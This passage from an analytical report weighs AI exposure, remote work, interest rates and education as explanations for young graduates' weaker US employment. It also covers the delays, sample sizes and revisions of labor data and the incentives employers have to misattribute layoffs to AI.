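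They also found that the national unemployment rate among college graduates under 29 averaged 3.1 percent in 2017–2019 and 3.7 percent in 2022–2025, while among older graduates it dipped from 1.9 to 1.8 percent. The increase came from occupations that can be done remotely, such as software engineering, where young graduates' unemployment rose by almost a full percentage point between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024. In occupations that require in-person work, such as mechanical engineering, the unemployment gap between young and older graduates widened in 2020 and soon returned to normal.

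From these figures, Emanuel and her co-authors estimate that remote work explains 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment up to 2024. The rise is only about 0.6 percentage points, so remote work would account for roughly 0.4. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It attributes to remote work anything that raised young people's unemployment in remote-friendly occupations relative to others. Those occupations include many technology jobs, which were also affected by the end of the pandemic hiring boom, so the estimate may include some of that effect. But AI is a poor explanation for this period, because the relative increase in remote-friendly occupations started before generative AI spread and persisted when they compared occupations with similar AI exposure.

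A reader of the post objected that experienced workers might want remote jobs and crowd beginners out of them. The three economists replied that moves between occupations are fairly rare, and that the share of the labor force in remote-friendly occupations has hardly changed. Another reader pointed out that the company evidence concerns software engineers, whose work and feedback are unusually easy to track. Harrington told Michigan Public, in *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* (2026), that the conclusion could change over the next few years.

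### Employers that actually went remote

Remote exposure only indicates which occupations suit remote work, so Lambert and Schindler also tested what happened where employers adopted it. They checked whether each firm had advertised any remote or hybrid jobs in a given occupational group in 2021 and 2022. They sorted the firms' occupational groups into a grid of five remote-exposure levels by five AI-exposure levels, and compared adopters with non-adopters in the same cell. Two insurers with a similar mix of clerks and analysts would be in the same cell even if only one offered remote work.

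After 2022, the junior share of hires and of postings fell by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points among adopters relative to non-adopters. The gap in postings was already widening by about 0.2 points a year before the pandemic, so the postings estimate is probably too high. The other results showed no such trend.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between two occupational scores, but the firms chose whether to offer remote work. Firms that could not find experienced people locally in 2021 might have offered remote jobs to recruit them, and would then have hired fewer beginners for the same reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite research suggesting that firms with remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If so, some of the difference between firms that adopted remote work and those that did not could come from AI. Lambert and Schindler had no comparable measure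 of AI adoption to check this.

### Interest rates and the 2022 hiring peak

Iscenko and Curto Millet think higher interest rates are a more plausible cause of the slump in entry-level jobs than AI, because postings for exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began to raise rates. They note that almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, and they doubt that companies could have reorganized work around AI so quickly. OpenAI opened ChatGPT's underlying model to other companies' software only in March 2023, and launched a business version of ChatGPT in August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 6 percent of large US firms said they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks.

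They also argue that occupations more exposed to AI tend to be more sensitive to interest rates. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. Job postings for exposed occupations also fell more than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause. Slowdowns usually hit young workers hardest, because fewer people change jobs and fewer entry-level positions open up.

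Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested the second argument and found the opposite. Occupations more exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates, largely because jobs such as construction are very sensitive to rates but have little exposure to AI. Their estimates of each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates come from a 2020 study by Gregor Zens and two colleagues, which Iscenko and Curto Millet also cite in support of their view. However, the estimates predate 2020 and mostly reflect how rate changes affect the production of goods, so they may understate the effect on software and finance in 2022.

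Everyone who was 22 to 25 in June 2026 was 21 or younger in June 2022, so few of them were looking for graduate jobs when hiring froze that year. The freeze can explain why the number of young workers fell in 2023, but for there to be a shortfall in 2026, hiring must have stayed weak since then. Iscenko and Curto Millet's timing argument is therefore strong for the first year after ChatGPT's release and much weaker after that.

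### How the payroll gap changes with each control

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors put the rival explanations into one comparison. For each occupation, they calculated the percentage change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds between November 2022 and June 2026. They then compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, while holding other characteristics of the occupations constant. (The 19 percent kept-pace gap compares the top two fifths with the other three, so it is a slightly different figure.)

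| Held constant | Gap in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| Dingel and Neiman's remote label | 17.3 | 4.0 |
| Lambert and Schindler's remote measure | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| Interest rates, remote measure and degrees | 8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, remote work explains about a sixth, and education explains half. With all three held constant, the gap is 8 points with a standard error of 5.7, so the 95 percent range runs from a decline of about 19 points to an increase of about 3. A gap of 8 points would matter a great deal to young workers, but it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In a second sample of firms observed since 2021 instead of 2018, the gap shrinks from 19.3 points to 5.1.

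How to read the education result depends on why education matters. Employers may think less of recent graduates because the pandemic disrupted schools and universities, or there may be fewer graduate jobs. In either case education is a confounder, and the smaller estimate, which holds education constant, is the better one. But AI may be replacing the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to their first job. Holding education constant would then remove part of the effect that the researchers are trying to measure. The economists treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

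Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates doesn't settle whether AI is the cause. Where more than 70 percent of workers have a degree, young people's employment fell overall, with only small differences by AI exposure. This suggests a problem with graduate jobs in general. Where fewer than 30 percent have a degree, employment rose overall but fell in the most exposed occupations, and the differences extended to workers as old as 30. Worse schooling or a glut of graduates is unlikely to explain a gap among people who mostly have no degree. But something other than AI may be hurting clerical work, which was already shrinking before ChatGPT.

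Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also make four arguments against explaining the gap away.

The gap kept widening through mid-2026, even though interest rates had stabilized and then fallen. This is good evidence against a temporary shock from higher rates as the cause. It is weaker evidence against remote work, which has not gone away. Still, a stable amount of remote work would need some delayed effect to produce a growing gap.

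Exposed occupations have lost more ground than a simple reversal of the pandemic boom would explain. They gained about 13 points on the least exposed occupations between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, when office workers kept their jobs and many others lost theirs. They have since lost about 30 points. The first 13 points of that loss returned them to their 2018–2019 position by about November 2022, and the other 17 put them below it. Still, the earlier gain shows that the gap between these groups can change by more than 10 points for reasons unrelated to generative AI.

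Young people's employment fell most in jobs where people hand tasks over to AI, and the link is weaker among older workers. The economists say that explanations based on interest rates, education or remote work do not predict this pattern. They are right about automation, because remote work doesn't explain why jobs that AI automates would differ from jobs in which it assists. Their argument is less convincing about age, because if distance makes beginners hard to train, remote work should also hit the youngest workers hardest.

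The Census Bureau's hiring data also show young workers losing ground in exposed industries, so the pattern is probably not peculiar to ADP's customers. But these industries also have the most office work, so the agreement between the two sources does little to show whether AI or remote work is the cause.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies used the Eloundou scores and the same measure of remote work. Lambert and Schindler found that controlling for remote work removes most of the AI effect, while the payroll study found that it removes little. The results differ partly because the studies measured different things.

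Lambert and Schindler tracked the junior share of hires, while Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tracked the number of young people employed. The junior share can fall even when junior hiring doesn't. If a firm goes from hiring 40 juniors and 60 seniors a year to hiring 40 juniors and 75 seniors, the junior share drops from 40 to 35 percent. Rising senior hiring explains part of the drop in the four countries, where hires into the two junior levels fell by 12 to 29 percent from their pre-pandemic average and senior hires rose by 5 to 21 percent. Remote work could therefore explain much of the shift toward experienced people, and AI could still have reduced the number of young workers in certain jobs.

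The two comparisons also cover different periods. Lambert and Schindler's main comparison uses 2017–2019 as its baseline and stops in 2025, so it includes the whole move to remote work but only the beginning of capable AI agents. The payroll comparison runs from November 2022, after most offices had settled on how much remote work to allow, to June 2026. Remote work could have caused more of the earlier decline and AI more of the later one.

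These differences don't explain everything, because the payroll economists got the opposite result when they repeated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, with the junior share of hires as the outcome and 2019 as the baseline. By 2025, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure was associated with a junior share 1.06 points lower when the model included only AI, and 1.52 points lower when it also included remote work. Including both changed the estimate for remote work from a fall of 0.32 points to a rise of 0.59.

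Even with the method and years matched, the ADP and Revelio data differ in whom they cover and how they define "junior". The ADP sample consists mostly of larger firms, has too much manufacturing and too little retail, and includes only firms that existed throughout the period. Revelio's records depend on who keeps an online profile. The ADP data classify a hire as junior by age, whereas Revelio uses the role. A 24-year-old who joins as a senior analyst is therefore junior only in the ADP data, while a 40-year-old who starts an entry-level job in a new field is junior only in Revelio's.

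One result of the repeated test should also reduce confidence in it. The joint estimate for AI in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, should have been about zero, but it was −0.59 relative to 2019, more than a third of the size of the 2025 figure. The junior share in exposed occupations evidently varies from year to year for reasons other than AI.

The results can depend heavily on which firms the data cover. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey. The two sources nearly agreed in professional services, information and finance, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They disagreed most in education, health and public administration, where the survey showed exposed jobs growing faster. The decline is therefore best established in office industries, where remote work is also common.

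### Canada: weak hiring where AI has little reach

Canada is a useful comparison because young people there have struggled in jobs that neither AI nor remote work could easily affect. Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, found that the deterioration since early 2023 was concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate exceeded 20 percent by mid-2026. Vacancies for entry-level jobs such as cashier and shelf stocker had fallen more sharply than other vacancies. Royer and Tapp attribute part of this to faster productivity growth in some industries that employ young people, which let businesses produce more without adding staff.

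*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), one of two Statistics Canada studies of AI's effect, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Mehdi and Frenette caution that some of the differences between occupations began before generative AI, and that post-pandemic adjustment, demographic change and trade tensions could all be involved.

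A second study, in November, focused on youth hiring. MoneySense covered it in *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reports that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as it would in a general slowdown. AI could still have reduced hiring further in exposed jobs, but a fall in youth hiring is a sign of AI displacement only if it is clearly larger in exposed occupations.

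Bank of Canada researchers found that since 2019, unemployed people in occupations highly exposed to AI have had more trouble finding work than other unemployed people, while workers in both groups have left or lost jobs at about the same rates. This resembles the US pattern of weaker hiring without more layoffs. But a comparison that starts in 2019 also includes the move to remote work.

The decline in young people's prospects extends beyond North America. *Young people, labour markets and AI* (OECD, 2026) reports a growing unemployment gap between young workers and everyone else across OECD countries. It finds no evidence so far that AI is responsible, because the trend began before ChatGPT and similar tools. Young people often have short contracts and little experience, so any slowdown affects them early.

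### Occupations that could separate the causes

Occupations with high exposure to AI but low exposure to remote work, or the reverse, are the most useful for telling the effects of the two apart. The payroll study gives examples, using Dingel and Neiman's labels for remote work.

| | Lower AI exposure | Higher AI exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot be done remotely | Electricians, janitors | Bank tellers, file clerks, receptionists |
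| Can be done remotely | Family therapists, mental health social workers | Software developers, accountants |

If remote work is the cause, employers should hire fewer beginners as therapists and social workers but not as tellers and file clerks. If AI is the cause, the decline should be among tellers and file clerks instead. Hiring of beginning software developers and accountants should fall in either case, so a decline there doesn't show which explanation is right.

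Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that among occupations that cannot be done remotely, young people's employment grew more slowly in those with higher AI exposure. Remote work is therefore unlikely to fully explain the slower growth. But the test uses little data. Only two occupations that can be done remotely fall in the least AI-exposed fifth, so the economists had to merge groups. The classification of jobs as remote or not is also questionable for jobs that involve the public. Separately, computers and online services have been reducing clerical work for decades.

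A company that orders its staff back to the office should start hiring beginners again if remote work was the reason it stopped, but not if AI was. The company that Emanuel and her co-authors studied did resume hiring beginners, but before AI could do much of a junior programmer's job. Repeating the comparison with companies that return to the office in 2026 or 2027 would be more informative. Researchers would have to exclude companies that use the order to make people quit, since replacing those people would also raise hiring.

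### Comparing firms that adopt AI

Data on which firms use AI would be more direct than occupational scores, but existing studies that use such data disagree. They find a sharp fall in junior employment at adopting firms in the United States but no such link in Denmark. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, drawing on work by Chandar and Bouke Klein Teeselink, point to four problems with these comparisons.

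Firms choose whether to adopt AI. Falling sales may lead one company both to buy AI and to stop hiring, while rapid growth at another adopter would hide any displacement.

Adoption is also hard to measure, and employers may stop hiring before they adopt. A law firm that expects AI to draft contracts next year may hire no trainees this year, when it still counts as a non-adopter. Both problems make adopters and non-adopters look more alike than they are.

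Finally, one firm's use of AI can affect hiring at other firms. If an accounting firm uses AI to lower its prices and takes clients from a competitor, the competitor may hire fewer juniors although it uses no AI. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would then show adopters doing better, even if total junior hiring had fallen. The comparison can also overstate job losses if people whom adopters turn down find work at non-adopters.

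Researchers could address the confounding in the occupational studies by recording both AI use and remote work at the same firms. They could then compare remote firms that use AI with remote firms that don't, and do the same for in-office firms. Neither data set allows this now. ADP removes firms' identities from its records, so the Stanford economists cannot link them to other sources on AI use. Lambert and Schindler can identify firms that offered remote work, but they found no measure of AI adoption that covers as many employers.

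## How late and how noisy are the data?

Even if researchers could cleanly separate the effects of AI and remote work, their warnings would depend on data that arrive late and come from shrinking samples. Most of the fastest sources omit either workers' occupation or their age, and the most detailed official sources take most of a year to appear.

### How long each source takes

The delays below run from the week or month that the data describe to first publication.

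| Source | Typical delay | Occupation and age detail | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly unemployment claims | 5 days | Neither in the national figures | One, a week later |
| Job postings | Days to weeks | Occupation, but not age | When vendors recode ads |
| Household survey (CPS) | 3 weeks | Both, in very small samples | Yearly, for new population estimates |
| Employer survey (CES) | 3 weeks | Neither, only industry | Two monthly, then yearly |
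| JOLTS | 5 weeks | Neither, only industry | One monthly, then yearly |
| ADP payroll records | Up to 2 months | Both, in large samples | When researchers change their processing |
| AI usage reports | 1 to 2 months, at irregular intervals | Tasks and occupations, but not age | Each release is a new snapshot |
| Unemployment-insurance wage records | 7 to 9 months | Industry, and age after linking | Small |
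| Yearly occupational wage survey | About 11 months | Occupation, but not age | Rare |
| O*NET | Partial updates every quarter | Tasks by occupation | A task list can be years old |

The delay is longer when measured from the event. The CPS asks about the week that includes the 12th of the month. If an employer withdraws a job offer on June 20, the July survey is the first that could detect it, and its results appear in early August, nearly seven weeks after the event.

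The yearly occupational wage survey covers about 1.2 million workplaces, which makes it the best official count of jobs by occupation. It reaches that size by combining samples from three years, so a sudden drop in jobs can take up to three years to show in full. When an employer doesn't respond, the survey uses the mix of occupations from a similar employer, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2021). If a law firm that has stopped hiring paralegals doesn't respond, the survey may overcount its paralegals.

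Employers report wages to state unemployment insurance offices every quarter, and these records cover about 97 percent of US jobs. The records take 7 to 9 months to reach the list from which BLS draws its employer sample (Manning and Mance, *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*). Data on weekly unemployment claims arrive much sooner, but a graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim benefits.

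Only the CPS and the ADP records give both occupation and age within two months. The CPS has a small, representative sample, and the ADP sample is large but not representative.

### Fewer answers and a missing month

From 2015 to 2025, the response rate fell from 87 to 69 percent in the household survey and from 62 to 42 percent in the employer survey, according to *Federal Statistics* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* lists the difficulty of reaching people, the time a survey takes and privacy fears among the reasons.

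The CPS sample is no larger than in 1981, at 60,000 eligible households, although the population it represents has grown by 61 percent. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2026 report to Congress on modernizing the survey, each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 twenty years ago. Fewer than 50 changed answers could move the national unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. In April 2025, BLS raised the smallest monthly change in the unemployment rate that the survey must be able to detect as statistically significant from 0.2 to 0.3 points.

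Because of the federal government shutdown from October 1 to November 12, 2025, the Census Bureau did not collect October data for the Current Population Survey, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has no household estimates for that month or for the fourth quarter. The BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* gives a response rate of 64.0 percent for November, the lowest on record. A change in the unemployment rate from September to November had to reach 0.26 percentage points to be statistically significant, compared with the usual 0.21 for a one-month change.

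Some of the shutdown's damage to the survey may last. *More than Missing Data* (Miller and Pitts, 2026), an Atlanta Fed study, compares households that joined the survey before and after the shutdown. For those that joined afterwards, 12 of 13 response rates were below trend. Households that joined earlier were responding unusually well, so the overall rate hid the problem. But households answer for four months, are out for eight, and return for four, so the last of the earlier group will leave the sample by January 2027. There are also no October 2025 data to compare with October 2026.

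Falling survey response rates can bias the results as well as make them noisier. Miller and Pitts report Cai and Baker's finding that people who were unemployed or outside the labor force were more likely to be missing from later interviews, which would lower the measured unemployment rate. The studies that the Government Accountability Office reviewed found little such bias, but none covered the years since 2021.

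BLS has also cut the detail it publishes. It lowered its target for the number of monthly employer-survey estimates from 25,450 in fiscal year 2020 to 22,900 in 2025, and no longer reports on some small industries. In February 2025 the government abolished three committees of outside experts and data users that had advised BLS.

An online version of the CPS, scheduled for 2027, should raise response rates. However, people may answer questions about job searches differently online than with an interviewer, which could shift the measured unemployment rate without any change in the labor market. To measure this effect, BLS wants to run the online and existing surveys side by side for about 18 months, which would cost about $60 million a year, but funding is uncertain. Without that test, economists could mistake the effect of the new survey format for displacement.

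### How far the first figures move

BLS revises its employer survey at least four times. The estimates for July 2023 are a fairly typical example.

| Published | Jobs added in July 2023 |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | 187,000 |
| September 2023 | 157,000 |
| October 2023 | 236,000 |
| February 2024 | 184,000 |
| February 2025 | 148,000 |

The first two revisions add late answers, which in 2024 raised the sample's coverage from about 60 percent at the first release to about 90 percent at the third. The February revisions, called benchmarks, replace the survey's estimate for the previous March with a count based mainly on unemployment-insurance records.

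PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists had expected a gain of 90,000 jobs in November, and that revisions removed 78,000 jobs from the September and October figures. The margin of error on a monthly estimate is about 130,000, so the reported loss of 6,000 is compatible with anything from a loss of 136,000 to a gain of 124,000, a range that includes the gain economists expected.

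Decker finds in *Measuring Payroll Employment* that revisions tend to be small but have grown in recent years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), the benchmark revision lowered the job count by 598,000 (0.4 percent) for March 2024 and by 861,000 (0.5 percent) for March 2025. The preliminary revision for March 2026 is a reduction of only 79,000.

Employment estimates can be much further off for a single industry than for the total. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) puts the information sector, which includes software publishers, 87,000 jobs above the monthly estimate, an error of 3 percent. The sector's benchmark revisions averaged 1.7 percent in either direction from 2014 to 2023, compared with about 0.1 percent for total employment, according to figures in the bureau's *BLS Establishment Survey National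 Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025). An estimated 2 percent fall in information jobs over a year could therefore be real or an ordinary survey error.

New firms are one reason for these errors. Manning and Mance estimate that BLS needs at least a year to add a new business to its sample. Until then, BLS estimates hiring at new firms with a model based on past patterns. If AI changes how many people startups hire, the model will be slow to reflect the change.

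### The smallest change the household survey can detect

The employer survey doesn't record age or occupation, so the CPS is the official monthly source for young workers in exposed jobs. Its precision depends on how many of them it interviews. For the share of young workers who are in exposed occupations, the formula is

Standard error = √(d × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of employed 22- to 25-year-olds interviewed and p is the share of them in exposed occupations. The survey interviews clusters of neighboring households and gives some respondents more weight than others, and the design effect, d, adjusts for both.

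The United States has roughly 12.6 million employed people aged 22 to 25. With one respondent for every 3,500 people, the survey reaches about 3,600 of them a month. If 40 percent of those respondents, or 1,440, work in exposed occupations and the design effect d is 1.5, the standard error of that share is √(1.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 3,600), or 1 percentage point. With one respondent for every 2,100 people, the rate 20 years ago, it would have been 0.77 points.

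Comparing one month with the same month a year earlier combines the noise in both figures, which raises the standard error of the change to 1.4 points (1 × √2). At the 90 percent confidence level that BLS generally uses, a change must exceed 1.645 standard errors to be statistically significant, so the share would have to fall by at least 2.3 points, from 40 to 37.7 percent. This is a kept-pace gap of 9 percent, meaning that exposed employment would have to fall that far behind the rest within a year.

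Even then, the survey would miss a true fall of exactly 2.3 points half the time, because chance would make the measured fall smaller than that in half of samples. The survey would detect a fall at least four times in five only if the true fall were at least about 3.5 points, a kept-pace gap of 14 percent.

These figures slightly overstate the noise, because half of the addresses in the sample were also in it a year earlier. The overlap helps less for people in their early twenties, because they move often and the survey follows addresses instead of people.

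The CPS sample is too small to track single occupations reliably. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the survey interviews only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in a month. For a group this small, the relative standard error of its estimated size is roughly √(d ÷ n), or 21 percent with 35 respondents. They found month-to-month swings of 20 percent or more, about what the formula predicts.

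### Pooling months, and the delay it adds

Averaging several months reduces the noise, but by less than one might hope, because three-quarters of the sample is the same from one month to the next. For an average of m months,

Standard error of the average = standard error of one month × √((1 + 2 × Σ (1 − k/m) × rₖ) ÷ m)

The sum runs over gaps of k = 1 to m − 1 months, and rₖ is the share of the sample that two months k apart have in common. It is 0.75 for one month, 0.5 for two, 0.25 for three, and zero for gaps of four to eight months. The formula assumes that people who answer again are still in the same kind of job. For three months it gives √(2.33 ÷ 3), or 0.88, compared with 0.58 for three separate samples.

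An average also describes the middle of its period, so a 12-month average is in effect 5.5 months older than the latest month.

| Months averaged | Standard error (points) | Smallest significant fall in a year | Fall detected four times in five | The same fall as a kept-pace gap | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.3 points | 3.5 points | 14% | None |
| 3 | 0.88 | 2.1 points | 3.1 points | 12% | 1 month |
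| 6 | 0.73 | 1.7 points | 2.6 points | 10% | 2.5 months |
| 12 | 0.56 | 1.3 points | 2.0 points | 8% | 5.5 months |

The ADP kept-pace gap, which widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, provides a realistic test. If exposed jobs across the country lost ground at that pace for a year, their share of young workers' employment would fall by about 1.2 points. Comparing single months a year apart would detect this about 22 percent of the time. Comparing 12-month averages would detect it about 47 percent of the time but take almost half a year longer.

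After three and a half years, a 19 percent gap would have cut the share by about 5 percentage points, twice the smallest drop that a single-month comparison can detect. The survey is therefore better for confirming a decline that has lasted several years than for detecting a new one.

### The summer peak in graduate unemployment

Much of the month-to-month change is seasonal. Recent graduates' unemployment, for example, jumps every June, when most of them start looking for work.

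BLS removes seasonal patterns from its main series, but a researcher who builds a special group, such as graduates aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, has to account for them separately. The simplest way is to compare one summer with earlier summers, as Fairlie and Wu did. This gives only one chance a year to observe new graduates when they are most vulnerable, and the sample is small. Suppose the survey reaches 1,000 recent graduates a month who are working or looking for work, and 7 percent of them are unemployed in summer. With the same design effect and overlap, unemployment in one summer would have to exceed the average of the previous four by about 1.6 points to be significant. The lack of a significant rise in 2026 therefore rules out a collapse in graduate hiring but not a 1-point rise in graduate unemployment.

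The latest payroll gap is measured from November 2022 to June, so seasonal hiring can also affect it. Employers hire for landscaping, construction and other outdoor jobs in summer, and these jobs are mostly in the less exposed group. Unless the data are seasonally adjusted, the gap could look wider in June than in November. The widening since July 2025 is safer evidence because it is measured between nearly the same times of year.

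### What is wrong with the fast payroll data

The ADP sample covers millions of workers, so sampling noise is a minor problem. Its main weaknesses are missing job titles, the selection of firms, and results that depend on how researchers process the records.

About 30 percent of workers in the sample have no job title, which is needed to assign an exposure score. The Stanford economists fill the gap with the worker's most recent title or, if there is none, the next one that appears. With this method, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 12 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. It fell by 7 percent using only earlier titles and by 8 percent with no titles filled in. All three versions show employment falling in the most exposed jobs and growing in the least exposed. The latest months have few later titles to use, so the newest figures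 could change as more titles come in.

The main sample keeps only firms present in every month, so a company that closed in 2025 is missing from the whole series, including the years when it was hiring. Employment growth since November 2022 differs widely between samples.

| Sample | Employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| ADP, only firms present throughout | +6.3% |
| ADP, all firms | −3.7% |
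| Official payroll total (BLS) | +3.1% |

Including all firms does not solve the problem, because firms also leave the data when they switch to another payroll company. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap between exposed and less exposed young workers in both ADP samples, which suggests that the choice of firms affects total employment more than it affects the gap. But neither sample can show whether young people are finding exposed work elsewhere. Very few firms in the main sample have fewer than 10 employees, so it misses most hiring by new, small companies.

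Estimates that compare workers within the same firm have proved fragile. The first version of the study, in August 2025, found that employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth had fallen by about 11 percent after adjustment for shocks to each firm. After the economists improved their data processing and added newer data, the original rules for selecting firms gave a decline of about 5 percent, which is not statistically significant. The estimated decline for the second most exposed fifth held up, at about 12 percent compared with 10 percent before. A warning based on the 11 percent figure would have been overstated, and the correction came from changes to the data rather than changes in the labor market.

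The records belong to ADP, so other researchers can download the results by occupation but can't check the underlying data.

### Why payroll and survey results differ

The CPS is too small to settle the question quickly. The natural check on ADP is the much larger American Community Survey, but its data arrive late. When the Stanford economists published their update in August 2026, the latest ACS data they could use were for 2024.

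The gap between the most and least exposed young workers for 2022 to 2024 was 13.2 points in the ADP payroll records and 2.2 points in the survey. Allowing for sampling error, the survey's result could range from a gap of 5.5 points to a 1.1-point lead for the most exposed workers, so sampling error alone can't explain the difference. Limiting the survey to full-time employees, as in the ADP data, only narrows its gap to 1.9 points.

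The two sources differ partly because their young workers are spread differently across industries. Professional services, information and finance, where the sources nearly agree, employ 34 percent of the young workers in the ADP sample but 22 percent in the survey. Education, health and public administration, where they disagree most, employ 16 percent in the ADP sample and 24 percent in the survey. As a rough check, reweighting the survey's industry results to match ADP's industry mix widens the survey's gap by about 4 points, more than a third of the difference between the sources.

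Population estimates also contribute to the difference between the survey and ADP. The CPS understated the 2024 population by 2.9 million, probably because it missed recent immigrants. The Census Bureau changed how it counts immigration in the 2024 American Community Survey, which altered how many people each respondent represents, and it advises users to compare percentages instead of totals across years. When the Stanford economists counted respondents without weighting them, the survey's gap grew from 2.2 to 4.7 points, still far below ADP's 13.2.

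The CPS samples are too small to confirm the payroll gap month by month, but much of the disagreement with the larger survey probably comes from which employers ADP covers. The size of the payroll gap is a poor estimate for the whole country, and an agency that budgeted for a national shortfall of 19 percent could considerably overestimate the need.

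## Can the indicators be gamed or misread?

Small samples and late data can distort an indicator by accident. Some distortion is deliberate, because employers, AI companies and governments all have something to gain or lose from numbers about AI and jobs. People can also draw a false conclusion from an accurate number. Independent data can expose a distorted figure, and the best way to prevent misreading is to state clearly what the figure measures.

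### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities rely on it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, after a stable link between interest rates and the money supply broke down when the Bank of England began to depend on it. People usually shorten Goodhart's law to the claim that a measure stops measuring well when it is used as a target.

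An indicator is useful because it normally moves with what it measures. Once people benefit from changing the indicator, they look for the easiest way to do it, which may leave what it measures unchanged. Some displacement indicators are much easier to manipulate than others. A company can change its stated reason for a layoff by editing a sentence, but to lower its payroll count it has to employ fewer people.

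| Who could move a number | Number | Cheap way to move it | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | Layoffs attributed to AI | Name a different reason | The firm's later hiring in the same occupations |
| Employees | Records of AI use | Use AI when the work doesn't need it | Surveys of how people spend their time |
| AI companies | Use of AI by task | Change how software sorts conversations | Outside researchers sort a sample again |
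| Governments | Official job figures | Put pressure on the agency, or fund less data collection | Private payroll records |

Job postings are also cheap to inflate, since an employer can advertise without intending to hire.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the reason each employer gives. The totals below come from *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), the yearly AI counts from *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), and the monthly AI counts from *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (中财网, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site.

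| Period | Announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | About 1,300 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

The share of announced job cuts attributed to AI more than quadrupled in a year, partly because the total number of cuts fell. If employers had announced as many cuts in 2026 as in 2025, the 142,393 attributed to AI would have been 12 percent of the total. Government cuts fell by 92 percent, which accounted for more than half of the drop in the total.

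One company probably accounts for much of the November jump. Procter & Gamble said that month that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, with the help of automation. Makers of consumer products announced 16,807 cuts in November, more than any other industry. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, accounted for 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Challenger counts cuts when employers announce them, so a four-year plan can enter the series in a single month. The count can therefore warn of layoffs long before they happen, but a sudden rise in it doesn't mean layoffs have suddenly risen.

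The AI-attributed cuts announced in 11 months are also small compared with ordinary turnover. In recent years, JOLTS has recorded more than 1.5 million layoffs and discharges in a typical month, so the announced cuts equal less than 1 percent of the layoffs over 11 months.

Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), an article in a trade publication, points out that Challenger's count reflects employers' stated reasons and does not independently measure what drove each cut. A simple formula separates the two ways in which those reasons can mislead:

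AI-attributed layoffs = (layoffs AI caused × share disclosed) + (other layoffs × share blamed on AI)

Suppose employers lay off 1,000 people, 100 of them because of AI. In public announcements, they correctly blame AI for 80 of those 100 layoffs and wrongly blame it for 18 of the other 900, so the count of layoffs attributed to AI is 98. A year later the layoffs are the same, but investors have started to reward talk of automation, and employers wrongly blame AI for 135 of the other 900. The count rises to 215, although AI has displaced no more people than before. On a legal form that could bring bad publicity, the same employers might disclose only 5 of the 100 AI layoffs and blame AI for none of the others, which gives a count of 5.

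Employers have reasons to blame AI too often for job cuts. TechEquity, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology and work, agrees with Brookings on its website *AI & Jobs* that companies have used AI as cover for pandemic over-hiring, and adds that some wanted to impress investors. It cites earnings calls and financial filings, often from the same quarter in which executives talked to journalists about AI. This evidence concerns motives and doesn't show how common the practice is.

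In other cases both explanations are true. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, attributing the technology industry's job losses in 2025 to both its rapid shift to AI and a decade of over-hiring. An employer with both reasons could honestly name either one, so the count of cuts attributed to AI can change with which reason is more fashionable to give.

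### New York's checkbox

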